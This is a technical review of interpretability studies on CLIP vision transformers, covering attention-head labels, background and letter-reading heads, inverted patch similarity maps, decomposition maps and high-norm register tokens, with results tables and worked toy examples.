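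Gandelsman and colleagues draw such maps for the descriptions that TextSpan found. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the output of the geolocation head L22H13 best matches "Photo taken in Paris, France" out of the head's 60 descriptions, and the patches that push the output in that direction are the ones on the tower. The head's first five descriptions name Thailand, the Netherlands, Spain, the southeastern United States and the Australian bush, so the Paris description is further down the list.

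A head could associate a photograph with Paris because of the tower, the style of the surrounding buildings or the color of the sky. Its label would be the same in each case, but its map would differ. An ordinary decomposition map for the same text would also include contributions from heads that respond to towers or metal structures as objects. The map for a shape head similarly supports its label, since areas with triangles contribute most to the direction labeled "An isosceles triangle".

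### Removing heads that respond to the background

If the place labels are right, removing the heads with those labels should make CLIP rely less on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with water or land backgrounds. Models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

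The researchers read the descriptions, marked the heads for geographic location and image location by hand, and mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. As a control, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Best of five random ablations | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
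| Location heads ablated | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

Higher worst-group accuracy alone does not confirm a head's label, because ablating randomly chosen heads can also raise it. On ViT-L/14, the best of five random choices gained 10.0 points, compared with 25.2 from ablating the location heads. On ViT-B/16, the best random choice gained more than half as much as the location heads. The location heads still beat the best random choice on all three models, by 5.2, 15.2 and 6.3 points, even though keeping the best of five favors the random control. Ablating heads with other clear labels, such as colors or letters, would have tested the place labels more directly.

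The results for the separate groups are stronger evidence, because a model that no longer uses the background should improve where the background is misleading and get worse where it helps.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
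| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases with a misleading background. It fell in four of the six cases with a helpful one, and the two exceptions were landbirds on land, where accuracy was already about 95% or higher. This is roughly what one would expect if the ablated heads carry information about the background. After the ablation, ViT-H/14 still misclassified most waterbirds on land, so either the background also affects the score in other ways or the model misclassifies these birds for other reasons.

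### How much of a label comes from the pool

TextSpan returns a list of descriptions for every head, whether or not the head has a role. The lists also depend on which descriptions are in the pool. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for general image descriptions, looked at the initial results, and then asked for more examples of patterns they had found, such as colors and letters, which brought the pool to 3,498 sentences. A head that varies partly with color could receive several color labels because the enlarged pool contains so many.

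The main test of the descriptions was an ablation that kept only the 64 late heads and reduced each one to 60 directions, which were the descriptions TextSpan had picked for that head. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% to 72.77%.

This result is weaker evidence for the quality of the labels than it seems. Each head in ViT-L/14 compresses its input into 64 numbers before producing its output, so its contributions, apart from constant terms, lie in a 64-dimensional space. Any 60 independent directions in that space preserve most of it, even if their labels are meaningless. The high accuracy confirms that the late heads contain most of the information needed for classification, but it would be possible even if the descriptions were poor.

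Shorter lists test the descriptions better, because each description has to account for more of the variation. Gandelsman and colleagues tried lists of 10 to 60 descriptions. At every size, the ChatGPT pool gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors, so its sentences fit the heads' outputs better than arbitrary directions do. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences, which ChatGPT wrote for the individual ImageNet classes, reached higher accuracy with fewer descriptions. At 60 descriptions the two ChatGPT pools gave similar results, so two different lists of labels for the same heads can preserve accuracy about equally well.

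In the published lists, at least 12 of the 16 heads in layer 20 have a named place among their first five descriptions, including heads whose lists otherwise have nothing in common. These heads probably don't all specialize in geography. The pool of descriptions may contain many place names whose embeddings point in unusual directions, which makes them useful for covering leftover variation. A single "Picture taken in Laos" is therefore poor evidence of a head's role, weaker than the five places in a row listed for L21H11.

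*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) offers an independent check with SITH, a method that labels heads from their weights, without collecting outputs for a set of images. SITH applies singular value decomposition to each head's value-to-output matrix, which splits the matrix into 64 pairs of directions. In each pair, the head reads one direction from a token and writes the other in response, and a singular value gives the pair's strength. SITH then projects the written directions into the joint space and expresses each as a sum of a few concepts. These concepts come from a different pool, ConceptNet, a database of about 1.35 million words and phrases.

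Some of the examples agree closely with TextSpan. For L20H4, where TextSpan lists images with two, three, five and seven subjects, the strongest written direction has the concepts "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos". For L22H7, which TextSpan labels with seasons, it has "late december" and "barren trees in winter". A direction in the place head L21H11 combines "ocean beach", "sandiego" and "southern california". Gentile and colleagues chose these examples for display, so they don't show how often the two methods agree across all 64 heads. But for these three heads, neither ChatGPT's choice of sentences nor the particular photographs can explain the match.

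SITH's own search affects how convincing its labels look. When choosing the next concept, it rewards concepts that cover what is still unexplained and also concepts that resemble those it has already chosen. Gentile and colleagues added the second reward because a search for the best fit alone produced lists of unrelated concepts. A coherent list is therefore partly a product of the rule. Even 50 concepts did not reproduce all the directions perfectly, although replacing the last layer's directions with their approximations hardly changed classification accuracy. (Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, but to make images and texts comparable it subtracts an average image embedding computed on the CC12M image collection.)

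Gentile and colleagues also found that ConceptNet reproduced the directions better than TextSpan's pool did. They point out that the TextSpan pool leaves out unsafe content, so it has no correct label for a direction for violence or nudity. They found such directions in CLIP in their experiments.

On Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues removed individual directions instead of whole heads. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly the concepts for each of the 4,096 directions in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 related to the background or location. Setting the strength of the related directions to zero raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1% on average. When they repeated the TextSpan intervention by setting heads to zero, they got 68.0%, about five points less than the original intervention, which replaced the heads with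 averages. That gap is larger than SITH's 2.6-point lead over zeroing heads, so the lead is weak evidence that single directions are better units than heads. But SITH used a different pool of labels and a different search, so its large gain makes it hard to dismiss the location roles as products of TextSpan.

### Units smaller than a head

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to other vision transformers. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) also studies specialized components in other models, and links a head's specialization to the principal directions along which its outputs vary. Its method strengthens some of these directions and weakens others to improve the match between images and text. This works only if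 the network's components already have directions relevant to the task. Like SITH, the method can keep one part of a head's output while suppressing another.

In CLIP's ResNets, whose image embedding comes from a single attention layer at the end, TextSpan's labels for whole heads look much less coherent. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* reports "slr", "vantage" and "jetta" for one head and "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery" for another. The paper attributes this to the layer having few heads compared with the number of concepts CLIP has learned, so each head has to handle many of them. The choice of candidate labels may also contribute, since this version used 30,000 common English words instead of whole sentences.

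The paper therefore labels pairs, each made up of one head and one neuron that feeds the attention layer. If $z_{i,n}$ is neuron $n$'s activation at position $i$, the pair contributes

$$r^{n,h}=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^{h}\,z_{i,n}\Big)\,w^{n,h}$$

where $w^{n,h}$ is the neuron's row in the head's value-to-output matrix. The bracket is a single number that changes from image to image, while the row never changes. A pair can therefore only move the image embedding back and forth along one direction. The paper presents this as an experimental result. Representing every pair by one direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, the same as for the intact model. But the formula already guarantees it, apart from constant terms. A neuron's total contribution adds up different rows for different heads, so one direction isn't enough. Representing each neuron by one direction gave 66.9%, and four directions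 gave 70.0%.

The ablation experiments are more informative because the formula does not predict their outcome. Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs and replacing the rest with their averages reduced accuracy by only about 5%. With just the strongest 10% kept, accuracy was nearly 38 points higher for pairs than for neurons.

One neuron responds most strongly to images of butterflies. Its pair with the head labeled "slr" has "butterfly" as its main description, and the images with the largest contributions show butterflies on clothing. The researchers chose this pair because its direction was closest to the word "butterfly". A randomly selected pair has a less convincing label, with "cnn" ranked first although its top images mostly show people. Splitting heads into smaller units makes more of them interpretable, but the pairs remain polysemantic, which means that one pair can respond to several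 unrelated things.

### Heads that read text in images

The letter heads are the best case for checking a head's role without relying on descriptions. A typographic attack exploits CLIP's ability to read words in a picture by adding a misleading one. For example, CLIP may classify a cat as a goose if the picture has the word "Goose" on it. If particular heads carry information about the written word to the class token, suppressing them should restore the correct answer.

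Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, search for these heads using random directions in place of a pool. They add words to unlabeled photographs, so they know which patches contain text. For a random direction $u$ in a head's output space, they compute at each patch

$$\alpha_i\,(v_i\cdot u-F), \qquad F=\sum_j \alpha_j\,(v_j\cdot u)$$

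where $v_i$ is the patch's value vector. The result is positive if giving patch $i$ a higher score before the softmax would strengthen the head's output along $u$. Unlike the gradient-times-attention rule, this calculation accounts for the weight that the other patches would lose.

The method keeps the positive results and compares their average over patches with text to their average over the other patches. A head scores high if the text patches dominate across many random directions and images. The calculation uses no description of letters. By default, the method selects heads that score at least one standard deviation above their layer's average.

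Liu and colleagues suppress a selected head by making the class token attend only to itself in that head, so the head passes on nothing from the patches. This changes the forward pass, including the input to later layers, whereas the Waterbirds ablation by Gandelsman and colleagues changed only direct effects.

On RTA-100, a set of photographs with misleading words, the intact ViT-H/14 model recognized the object in 53.4% of cases and chose the written word in 42.0%.

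| Heads suppressed | Object recognized (%) | Written word chosen (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.5 | 27.1 | 83.9 |
| 15 (default) | 76.3 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| 24 | 75.9 | 14.0 | 83.2 |

Four heads account for more than half of the improvement, and suppressing nine more than the default 15 makes almost no difference. Reading is therefore concentrated in a small group of heads, though no single head is responsible for all of it. Accuracy on clean images barely changes, so the suppressed heads can't be essential for recognizing ordinary objects.

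A second paper by the same group reaches a similar result with learned features. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a network that rewrites each head's output as a combination of a few features. They then measure how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another. A feature that responds to ducks is active on images that resemble each other, while one that responds to writing is active on a lens, a shop sign and a book cover. They therefore treat heads whose features have unusually dissimilar images as candidates for reading text. In the last fifth of the layers of all five OpenCLIP models tested, these were mostly the heads in which text patches influenced the features most.

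This method also selects only the extreme heads in each layer, leaving the rest unassigned. Suppressing the selected heads raised object accuracy on RTA-100, averaged over the five models, from 55.1% to 69.9% with the similarity measure and 70.8% with the measure based on text patches. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.0 and 0.4 points, respectively. According to Liu and colleagues, Basile and colleagues also found letter-reading heads in late layers. Although the researchers had added letter descriptions to the pool by hand, this finding and the suppression experiments support the letter-reading role much better than TextSpan's lists alone could.

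The label is still incomplete for some of these heads. On ViT-bigG/14, the largest model tested, suppressing them on every image lowered clean accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with that on images without text. The heads must therefore also contribute something useful to ordinary photographs, and we can't tell what it is from a list of letters.

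## Where in the network localized evidence can be read

Patch-state maps are computed from each patch's own vector, and decomposition maps from what each patch contributes to the class token. The two kinds of map are nearly opposite for the same image. Patch-state maps usually score the background above the object, while contributions from the last layer usually highlight the object. This is puzzling because the last layer computes its contributions from the same patch vectors that give inverted maps when projected directly.

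### Patch states score the object below its background

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) measured the inversion on PartImageNet++, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. They made patch-state maps for a caption naming the object, then counted the images in which the average value was higher on the object's patches than on all the other patches. With a map unrelated to the object, this would happen in about 50% of images.

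| Model | Second-to-last layer (%) | Last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0 | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.5 | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet classifier | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| DeiT-S/16, ImageNet classifier | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Schaffer and colleagues mainly report results for the second-to-last layer because the score doesn't use the patch vectors output by the last layer, so training doesn't directly optimize them. The inversion is weaker in the last layer of both CLIP models but still clear.

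Most of the tested ImageNet classifiers have upright maps, but DeiT-S/16 has inverted maps for almost every image and still classifies 90.6% of these photographs correctly, so an inverted map doesn't imply a bad model. SigLIP judges each image-text pair separately, without the softmax that makes all the captions in a batch compete in CLIP's training. Schaffer and colleagues trained a version of SigLIP with a class token, and its maps were also inverted, which rules out this competition as the explanation for CLIP's inversion. All 29 models in a series of OpenCLIP networks of different sizes had inverted maps too, with the object scoring higher than the background in 2.0% to 13.8% of images. More data and longer training mostly strengthened the inversion.

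Other researchers had noticed this earlier. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) calls it "opposite visualization". *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) shows photographs, each paired with a phrase describing one object. The ten patches least similar to the phrase cluster on that object, while the ten most similar are scattered over the background. *AnchorPrune* (2026) uses the inversion to speed up a model that answers questions about images. It discards most of the model's 576 image tokens. When it kept 32 tokens, choosing them by negated similarity instead of plain similarity raised one benchmark score from 74.2 to 85.3. The paper doesn't claim that CLIP's similarities are inverted everywhere.

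Turning the map upside down may therefore find the object, but it doesn't make the patch vectors a good match for the object's name.

### Contributions point at the object

*TraceCLIP* compares patch states with contributions on the validation photographs of COCO, which have a labeled box around each object. It uses three measures:

- Region accuracy averages the vectors of all patches inside a box and checks whether the average has its highest cosine with the right category name.
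- Pointing accuracy is the share of hits in the pointing test, with the category name as the text and the box as the target.
- The in-out gap is the average response inside the box minus the average response outside it, so an inverted map has a negative gap.

Using the annotated boxes lets the vectors be evaluated separately from object finding. Region accuracy tests whether the patches on a dog match "dog" better than "horse", and the other two measures test whether "dog" matches those patches better than it matches the rest of the picture.

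| Vectors compared with the text | ViT-B/16: region / pointing (%) | Gap | ViT-L/14: region / pointing (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch states | 11.3 / 19.9 | −0.042 | 8.7 / 14.0 | −0.048 |
| Values, last layer | 8.4 / 21.8 | 0.000 | 7.4 / 26.4 | 0.005 |
| Contributions, fourth layer from the end | 7.9 / 38.4 | 0.021 | 35.8 / 60.8 | 0.188 |
| Contributions, third from the end | 25.5 / 60.9 | 0.132 | 32.9 / 60.9 | 0.180 |
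| Contributions, second from the end | 37.0 / 62.7 | 0.215 | 42.8 / 64.9 | 0.257 |
| Contributions, last layer | 43.1 / 65.7 | 0.275 | 47.1 / 68.9 | 0.287 |

The negative gaps for the final patch states agree with the inversion Schaffer and colleagues found on other photographs. Contributions from the last layer of ViT-B/16 more than triple pointing accuracy and nearly quadruple region accuracy.

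A pointing accuracy of 65.7% would be hard to reach if the contributions highlighted whatever stands out in a photograph, regardless of the text. The brightest patch would then be in the same place for every category, but COCO photographs often contain several kinds of objects in different places, and a fixed patch can lie only in the boxes that overlap there. A control with the wrong category names would be better evidence. The highest possible accuracy is also below 100%, because if a picture shows three dogs standing apart, the brightest patch for "dog" can be inside only one of their boxes.

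In ViT-B/16, most of the improvement in pointing accuracy comes between the fourth and third layers from the end, where it rises from 38.4% to 60.9%. Region accuracy keeps rising until the last layer. In ViT-L/14, pointing accuracy is already high four layers from the end, and two of the three measures drop slightly in the next layer. This range matches the last four attention layers, which mattered most for zero-shot accuracy in the mean ablations.

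The fourth layer from the end of ViT-B/16 may still contain information about where the dog is, despite its weak result. The test projects each contribution straight into the joint space, so it finds only evidence that already points in a direction the text encoder uses. Later layers can still convert evidence that points in other directions.

### The last block, part by part

To find where the evidence gets lost, *TraceCLIP* also compares the parts of the last block with the text. If $X_{\text{in}}$ is a patch's vector at the entrance to the block, $U$ the update from attention and $M$ the update from the MLP, the output is

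$$X_{\text{out}} = X_{\text{in}} + U + M$$

| Part of the last block | ViT-B/16: region / pointing (%) | Gap | ViT-L/14: region / pointing (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, $X_{\text{in}}$ | 5.2 / 15.7 | −0.013 | 0.9 / 12.2 | −0.014 |
| Attention output, $U$ | 35.7 / 48.9 | 0.091 | 37.9 / 55.5 | 0.111 |
| Sum, $X_{\text{in}} + U$ | 15.1 / 19.2 | −0.043 | 9.9 / 13.8 | −0.048 |
| MLP output, $M$ | 0.4 / 26.2 | 0.002 | 3.2 / 26.4 | 0.013 |
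| Final output, $X_{\text{out}}$ | 11.3 / 19.9 | −0.042 | 8.7 / 14.0 | −0.048 |
| Final output with $M$ averaged over patches | 10.6 / 18.1 | −0.046 | 8.7 / 13.6 | −0.050 |

In ViT-B/16, patches point at the object 15.7% of the time at the attention layer's input and 48.9% of the time at its output. Adding the input back lowers this to 19.2%, and the MLP then changes it by less than one percentage point.

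Adding $X_{\text{in}}$ to $U$ loses no information, since subtracting it would recover $U$ exactly. But it obscures the evidence when we measure cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the whole vector. In the following made-up example, the embedding of "a dog" points along the first axis, and a dog patch and a grass patch enter the block with the same long vector.

| | Dog patch | Cosine with "a dog" | Grass patch | Cosine with "a dog" |
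|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 10) | 0 | (0, 10) | 0 |
| Attention output | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (3, 4) | 0.60 |
| Sum | (1, 10) | 0.10 | (3, 14) | 0.21 |

The long input pulls both sums toward the second axis, so the cosines shrink and come closer together. Their order also flips because the grass patch's update, though it points less directly at "a dog", is five times as long and moves the sum further along the first axis. A cosine computed on the attention output alone ignores this length, but the length affects the cosine once the block adds the input.

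In CLIP ViT-B/16, the gap is −0.013 for the input and 0.091 for the attention output. Adding these gaps would give 0.078, but the measured gap for the sum of the input and attention output is −0.043. Normalizing the vectors must account for the difference. Longer updates at background patches would produce this result, but the published figures don't include the lengths needed to check.

Using a different task, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already traced the problem to the same addition in *ClearCLIP*. They assigned each patch the category whose name it matched best and compared the result with human labels on COCO-Stuff, which cover backgrounds such as grass and sky as well as objects. In the last block of ViT-B/16, the mean intersection over union (the overlap score, averaged over categories) was 11.6 for the attention output alone, 0.01 for the input alone and 4.4 for their sum.

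Lan and colleagues also examined why the input dominates. The largest values in CLIP's patch vectors grow with depth, and in the last layer they are nearly 90 times as high as in early layers. These peaks fall in a few of the 768 coordinates, mostly the same ones for every patch, so all the patch vectors point in similar directions and cosine similarity separates them poorly. Segmentation improved when Lan and colleagues multiplied the attention output by a larger factor before adding the input, and it got worse with a factor below 1. The input vector has a much larger norm in ViT-L/14, where plain patch states do even worse.

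A component that is identical at every patch adds the same amount to every inner product with the text. Shared coordinates can therefore explain why the map becomes faint, but not why the background scores higher than the object. That also requires a difference between the two, either in the inputs or in the lengths of the vectors.

The MLP cannot be the main cause, because most of the damage is already there before it acts. As a further check, the last row of the table shows the result of replacing the MLP's output at every patch with the average over all patches in the image, which removes its patch-specific effects. The map stays inverted. The MLP lowers region accuracy in ViT-B/16 from 15.1% to 11.3%, but its average alone lowers it to 10.6%, so this small loss seems to come from the part of its output that is the same at every patch.

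An ablation by Lan and colleagues is consistent with this. They used a modified attention layer in which patches attend to patches with similar queries, and averaged the segmentation scores over five datasets. Removing only the input raised the average from 27.3 to 33.7, removing only the MLP lowered it to about 25.9, and removing both raised it to 37.5. Without the input, the MLP receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, which may be why keeping it lowers the score.

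Lan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's patch vectors lose local detail because training rewards only a match between the whole image and the whole text. This can't be the full explanation, because most of the ImageNet classifiers that Schaffer and colleagues tested have upright maps, even though they also learned from labels for whole images.

A simpler answer to the puzzle is that the two maps decode the same vector differently. Writing $x_i$ for the vector with which patch $i$ enters the last block, the patch-state map for that layer and the last layer's contributions compare the text with

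$$P\,\mathrm{LN}_{\text{final}}(x_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\sum_h \alpha_i^h\,W_{VO}^h\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

CLIP never computes the left-hand expression for a patch. Anything from a patch passes through the heads' value-to-output matrices $W_{VO}$ before it reaches the projection $P$. Training therefore shapes the patch vectors to suit those matrices, which can rotate a vector or reverse its sign. Schaffer and colleagues obtained their 2.0% for ViT-B/16 from the patch vectors just before the last block.

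### Whether attention weighting does the localizing

*TraceCLIP* attributes much of the contributions' advantage over the values to the class token's attention weights, which the values leave out. Its evidence is that pointing accuracy in ViT-B/16 rises from 21.8% with the values to 65.7% with the contributions. This comparison is fair only if both sets of vectors went through the same value-to-output matrices.

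The paper describes its value vectors as "merged across heads and projected" into the joint space. It does not mention the attention layer's output matrix, which is one of the two factors in $W_{VO}$. In ViT-B/16, the merged values have 768 dimensions, the same as a token's vector. Code that skips the output matrix would therefore run without an error, but it would pass vectors in the wrong basis to the final projection.

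The usual way to read values includes this matrix. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021), which introduced MaskCLIP, removes the queries and keys but keeps the value layer and the linear layer after it. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes reading only the value path of the final block as a widely adopted reference method. In the figures Lan and colleagues collected, MaskCLIP averages 28.0 on the five segmentation datasets with ViT-B/16, against 12.6 for plain patch states.

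*TraceCLIP*'s segmentation results also conflict with its first comparison. The table shows averages over the same five datasets for ViT-B/16. The last row is from Lan and colleagues.

| Vectors compared with the category names | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|
| Final patch states | 11.9 |
| Contributions, last layer | 25.6 |
| Values, last layer | 26.3 |
| Attention output, last layer | 27.6 |

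Here the values do slightly better than the contributions, and both score more than twice as high as the final patch states. Yet in the COCO test, the values had a lower region accuracy than the final patch states, 8.4% against 11.3%. Vectors that label patches much better should also label boxes better, so the two experiments most likely projected the values differently. The segmentation method in *TraceCLIP* passes its value features through the output matrix. If the COCO test did not, the rise from 21.8% to 65.7% is mostly due to the missing matrix.

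A separate problem is that cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. If a layer had only one head, a patch's contribution would be its value vector multiplied by a positive attention weight, so the two would have the same cosine with any text. In the earlier example with the dog and the grass, head 1 would pass on (0.5, −0.1) from the dog patch at full weight. At its actual weight of 0.6, it passes on (0.30, −0.06), which is shorter but points the same way.

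With several heads, attention can change the direction of a patch's summed vector by weighting some heads more than others. In the example, adding both heads at full weight gives (0.6, 0.1) for the dog patch and (−0.3, 0.7) for the grass patch, with cosines to "a dog" of 0.99 and −0.39. With the actual attention weights, the vectors are (0.32, −0.02) and (0.04, 0.34), and the cosines are 1.00 and 0.12. Weighting narrows the gap between the patches here because head 2 attends strongly to the grass. The numbers are invented, but they show that weighting does not necessarily improve localization.

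If a test uses inner products, the total attention that a patch receives also affects the result. A patch that gets ten times the attention gets ten times the response, so the map may locate a dog partly because the class token tends to attend to animals. *TraceCLIP* specifies a cosine for region accuracy but not for the two localization measures. Even region accuracy depends on vector length, because the test averages the vectors in a box before taking the cosine, and patches that receive more attention have longer vectors that count for more in the average.

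Segmentation without a background category removes this influence. Each patch gets the category with the highest response, and multiplying a patch's vector by ten multiplies all its responses equally, so the same category stays highest. The attention weights gave no advantage here, with contributions scoring 25.6 and values 26.3. This suggests that the value-to-output matrices already make the patches readable in terms of the text. The class token's attention may still help decide which patch responds most strongly. Running the pointing test on values passed through the output matrix, once with cosines and once with inner products, would measure this.

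The full attention output is a poor substitute for this control. Its pointing accuracy is 48.9%, compared with 65.7% for the contributions, and *TraceCLIP* also takes this gap as a sign that the class token's attention selects relevant patches. But the attention output at a grass patch may include a lot of information from the dog, while a contribution contains only what the class token received from that one patch in that layer. The contributions would therefore be better localized even if the attention weights favored no patches.

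### One classifier with upright or inverted patches

Schaffer and colleagues prove that a model's answers don't determine whether its patch-state map is upright. Their proof uses a toy problem in which an image is a row of $N$ numbers. One number, at a random position, belongs to an object of some class, and the rest are background noise. For each class, the best possible classifier computes the evidence at every position, a positive number that is large where the value looks more like that class than like background. It then sums the evidence.

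A transformer with one attention layer can do this exactly. Each patch starts with its own evidence $E_n$ for the class, and the class token starts with none. All the attention weights are equal, and the value matrix multiplies every vector by $(N+1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a number that the designer can choose. Every token, including the class token, therefore receives the same update, $\alpha$ times the total evidence $V$. The classification head then divides by $\alpha$. (It also takes a logarithm and adds a constant for each class, which do not change the order of the patches.) This gives

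$$\text{class token: } \frac{\alpha V}{\alpha} = V, \qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } \frac{E_n + \alpha V}{\alpha} = V + \frac{E_n}{\alpha}$$

Changing $\alpha$ changes the patch's score but not the class token's output. Suppose the evidence is 4 at the object and 1 at each of two background positions, so $V = 6$.

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
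| 1 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| −1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 6.04 | 6.01 |

The map is upright when $\alpha = 1$, inverted when $\alpha = -1$, and almost flat when $\alpha = 100$. All three networks give the same answer for every image, so no loss based on their answers can distinguish them. The theorem covers $\alpha > 0$ and $\alpha \le -1$, and it holds on average over images, because a background value can happen to look like the object. It excludes values between −1 and 0 because the input to the logarithm could be negative there. With a linear head, which real networks use, any $\alpha$ except zero works, but the predicted probabilities are no longer exact.

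The theorem doesn't predict which version training will produce, so Schaffer and colleagues trained hundreds of small vision transformers on artificial images, each with one object patch on a noisy background. Contrastive networks mostly ended up inverted when the object varied much more or much less strongly than the background, and upright when the two varied about equally. In some settings, three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave one upright, one inverted and one uninformative map. Real CLIP models are far more consistent, so something in their data or training seems to favor inversion, but neither the proof nor these experiments identify it.

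In the toy network, the patches' contributions to the class token rank the object above the background, even where the patch-state map is inverted. Schaffer and colleagues study only patch states, but this result follows from the formulas in the proof. Patch $n$ adds $\alpha E_n$ to the class token through the attention layer, and dividing by $\alpha$ leaves $E_n$. In all three rows of the table, the contributions are 4 for the object and 1 for each background patch, and they sum to 6. The patch-state map inverts because of the patch's own residual vector, which the class token never receives.

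Suppose a one-layer network has equal attention weights and each patch starts with information only about itself. Changing one patch from grass to dog then changes only that patch's contribution, which accounts for the whole change in the total. If two such networks compute the same total for every image, a patch's contributions in the two networks can differ only by a constant that is the same for every image. Their decomposition maps must therefore respond to changes in the image in the same way, even though their weights may be very different.

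CLIP does not meet these conditions. Its attention weights depend on the image, so changing one patch also changes how much the class token takes from the others. It also has many layers before the last one, and an earlier layer could copy the evidence for "dog" from the dog patch to a grass patch, where the class token could collect it. The total would be the same, but the largest contribution would come from the grass patch.

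## Why a late patch position may not stand for its own pixels

A decomposition map assigns each token's contribution to the image patch where that token started. By the last layers, however, the token may contain information from anywhere in the image, so a bright patch on the map may be due to pixels elsewhere.

### A dog stored in the sky

Suppose an image has three patches, a dog, some grass and the sky, and the network has two attention layers. We represent each token by one number, the amount of evidence for "a dog" that it passes to a token attending only to it. In the first layer, the sky token attends to the dog token with a weight of 0.8 and to itself with a weight of 0.2. All the other tokens attend only to the grass token, which adds no evidence for "a dog". In the second layer, the class token attends mostly to the sky token.

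| | Dog | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the first layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence after the first layer | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Class token's attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.10 | 0 | 0.64 |

The decomposition map assigns 0.64 to the sky and 0.10 to the dog, although the sky's pixels supplied no evidence. The full 0.74 comes from the dog's patch, and the sky token only passes on its 0.64. If the attention weights stayed the same, painting over the dog would remove the full 0.74.

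### Background tokens that describe the whole image

Something similar happens in real vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found a few patch tokens whose vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. They studied these high-norm tokens mainly in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without text. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens were high-norm. These tokens tended to sit on patches that looked like their neighbors, such as plain background. A classifier given only one high-norm token identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, against 17.1% with an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network detects redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

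In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated these tests on other models, including OpenCLIP-B. They counted the longest 2% of token vectors as high-norm and trained linear models to read information from single output tokens.

| Read from one OpenCLIP-B token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class, accuracy (%) | 59.22 | 69.48 |
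| Pixels of its own patch, error | 572.54 | 983.69 |
| Its exact position, accuracy (%) | 6.76 | 8.19 |
| Average distance from its true position, in patches | 3.87 | 6.38 |

The first two rows agree with the findings on DINOv2. The position results are mixed. Predictions from high-norm tokens gave the exact position slightly more often than predictions from ordinary tokens, but were further off when wrong. Baxevanakis and colleagues nevertheless count these results as support for the claim that high-norm tokens lose local information.

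The ordinary tokens matter more for a heatmap because they make up 98% of it. One randomly chosen ordinary token was enough to identify the right class out of 1,000 in 59% of the images, compared with 75.77% for the class token. Many of these tokens lie on the object, so the 59% figure doesn't measure how far information spreads. But ImageNet photographs also contain plenty of background, so some of the successes very likely came from background tokens.

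### Moving the storage out of the picture

Darcet and colleagues eliminated the high-norm patches by training networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the network discards at the end. This worked in all three kinds of model they trained, including an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, whose zero-shot ImageNet accuracy barely changed (59.9% without registers and 60.1% with them).

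In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect without retraining. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the high-norm tokens appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons (the MLP's hidden units) seem to produce them. The researchers took each of these neurons' highest activation, copied it to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token then appeared at the chosen position. When they added an empty token to the input and moved the activations there, no outliers remained among the image patches and zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the storage, but not at any particular place in the picture.

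The class token's average attention map in the last layer also matched object outlines better. Its mean intersection over union rose from 34.7 to 40.0, though the share of correctly labeled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

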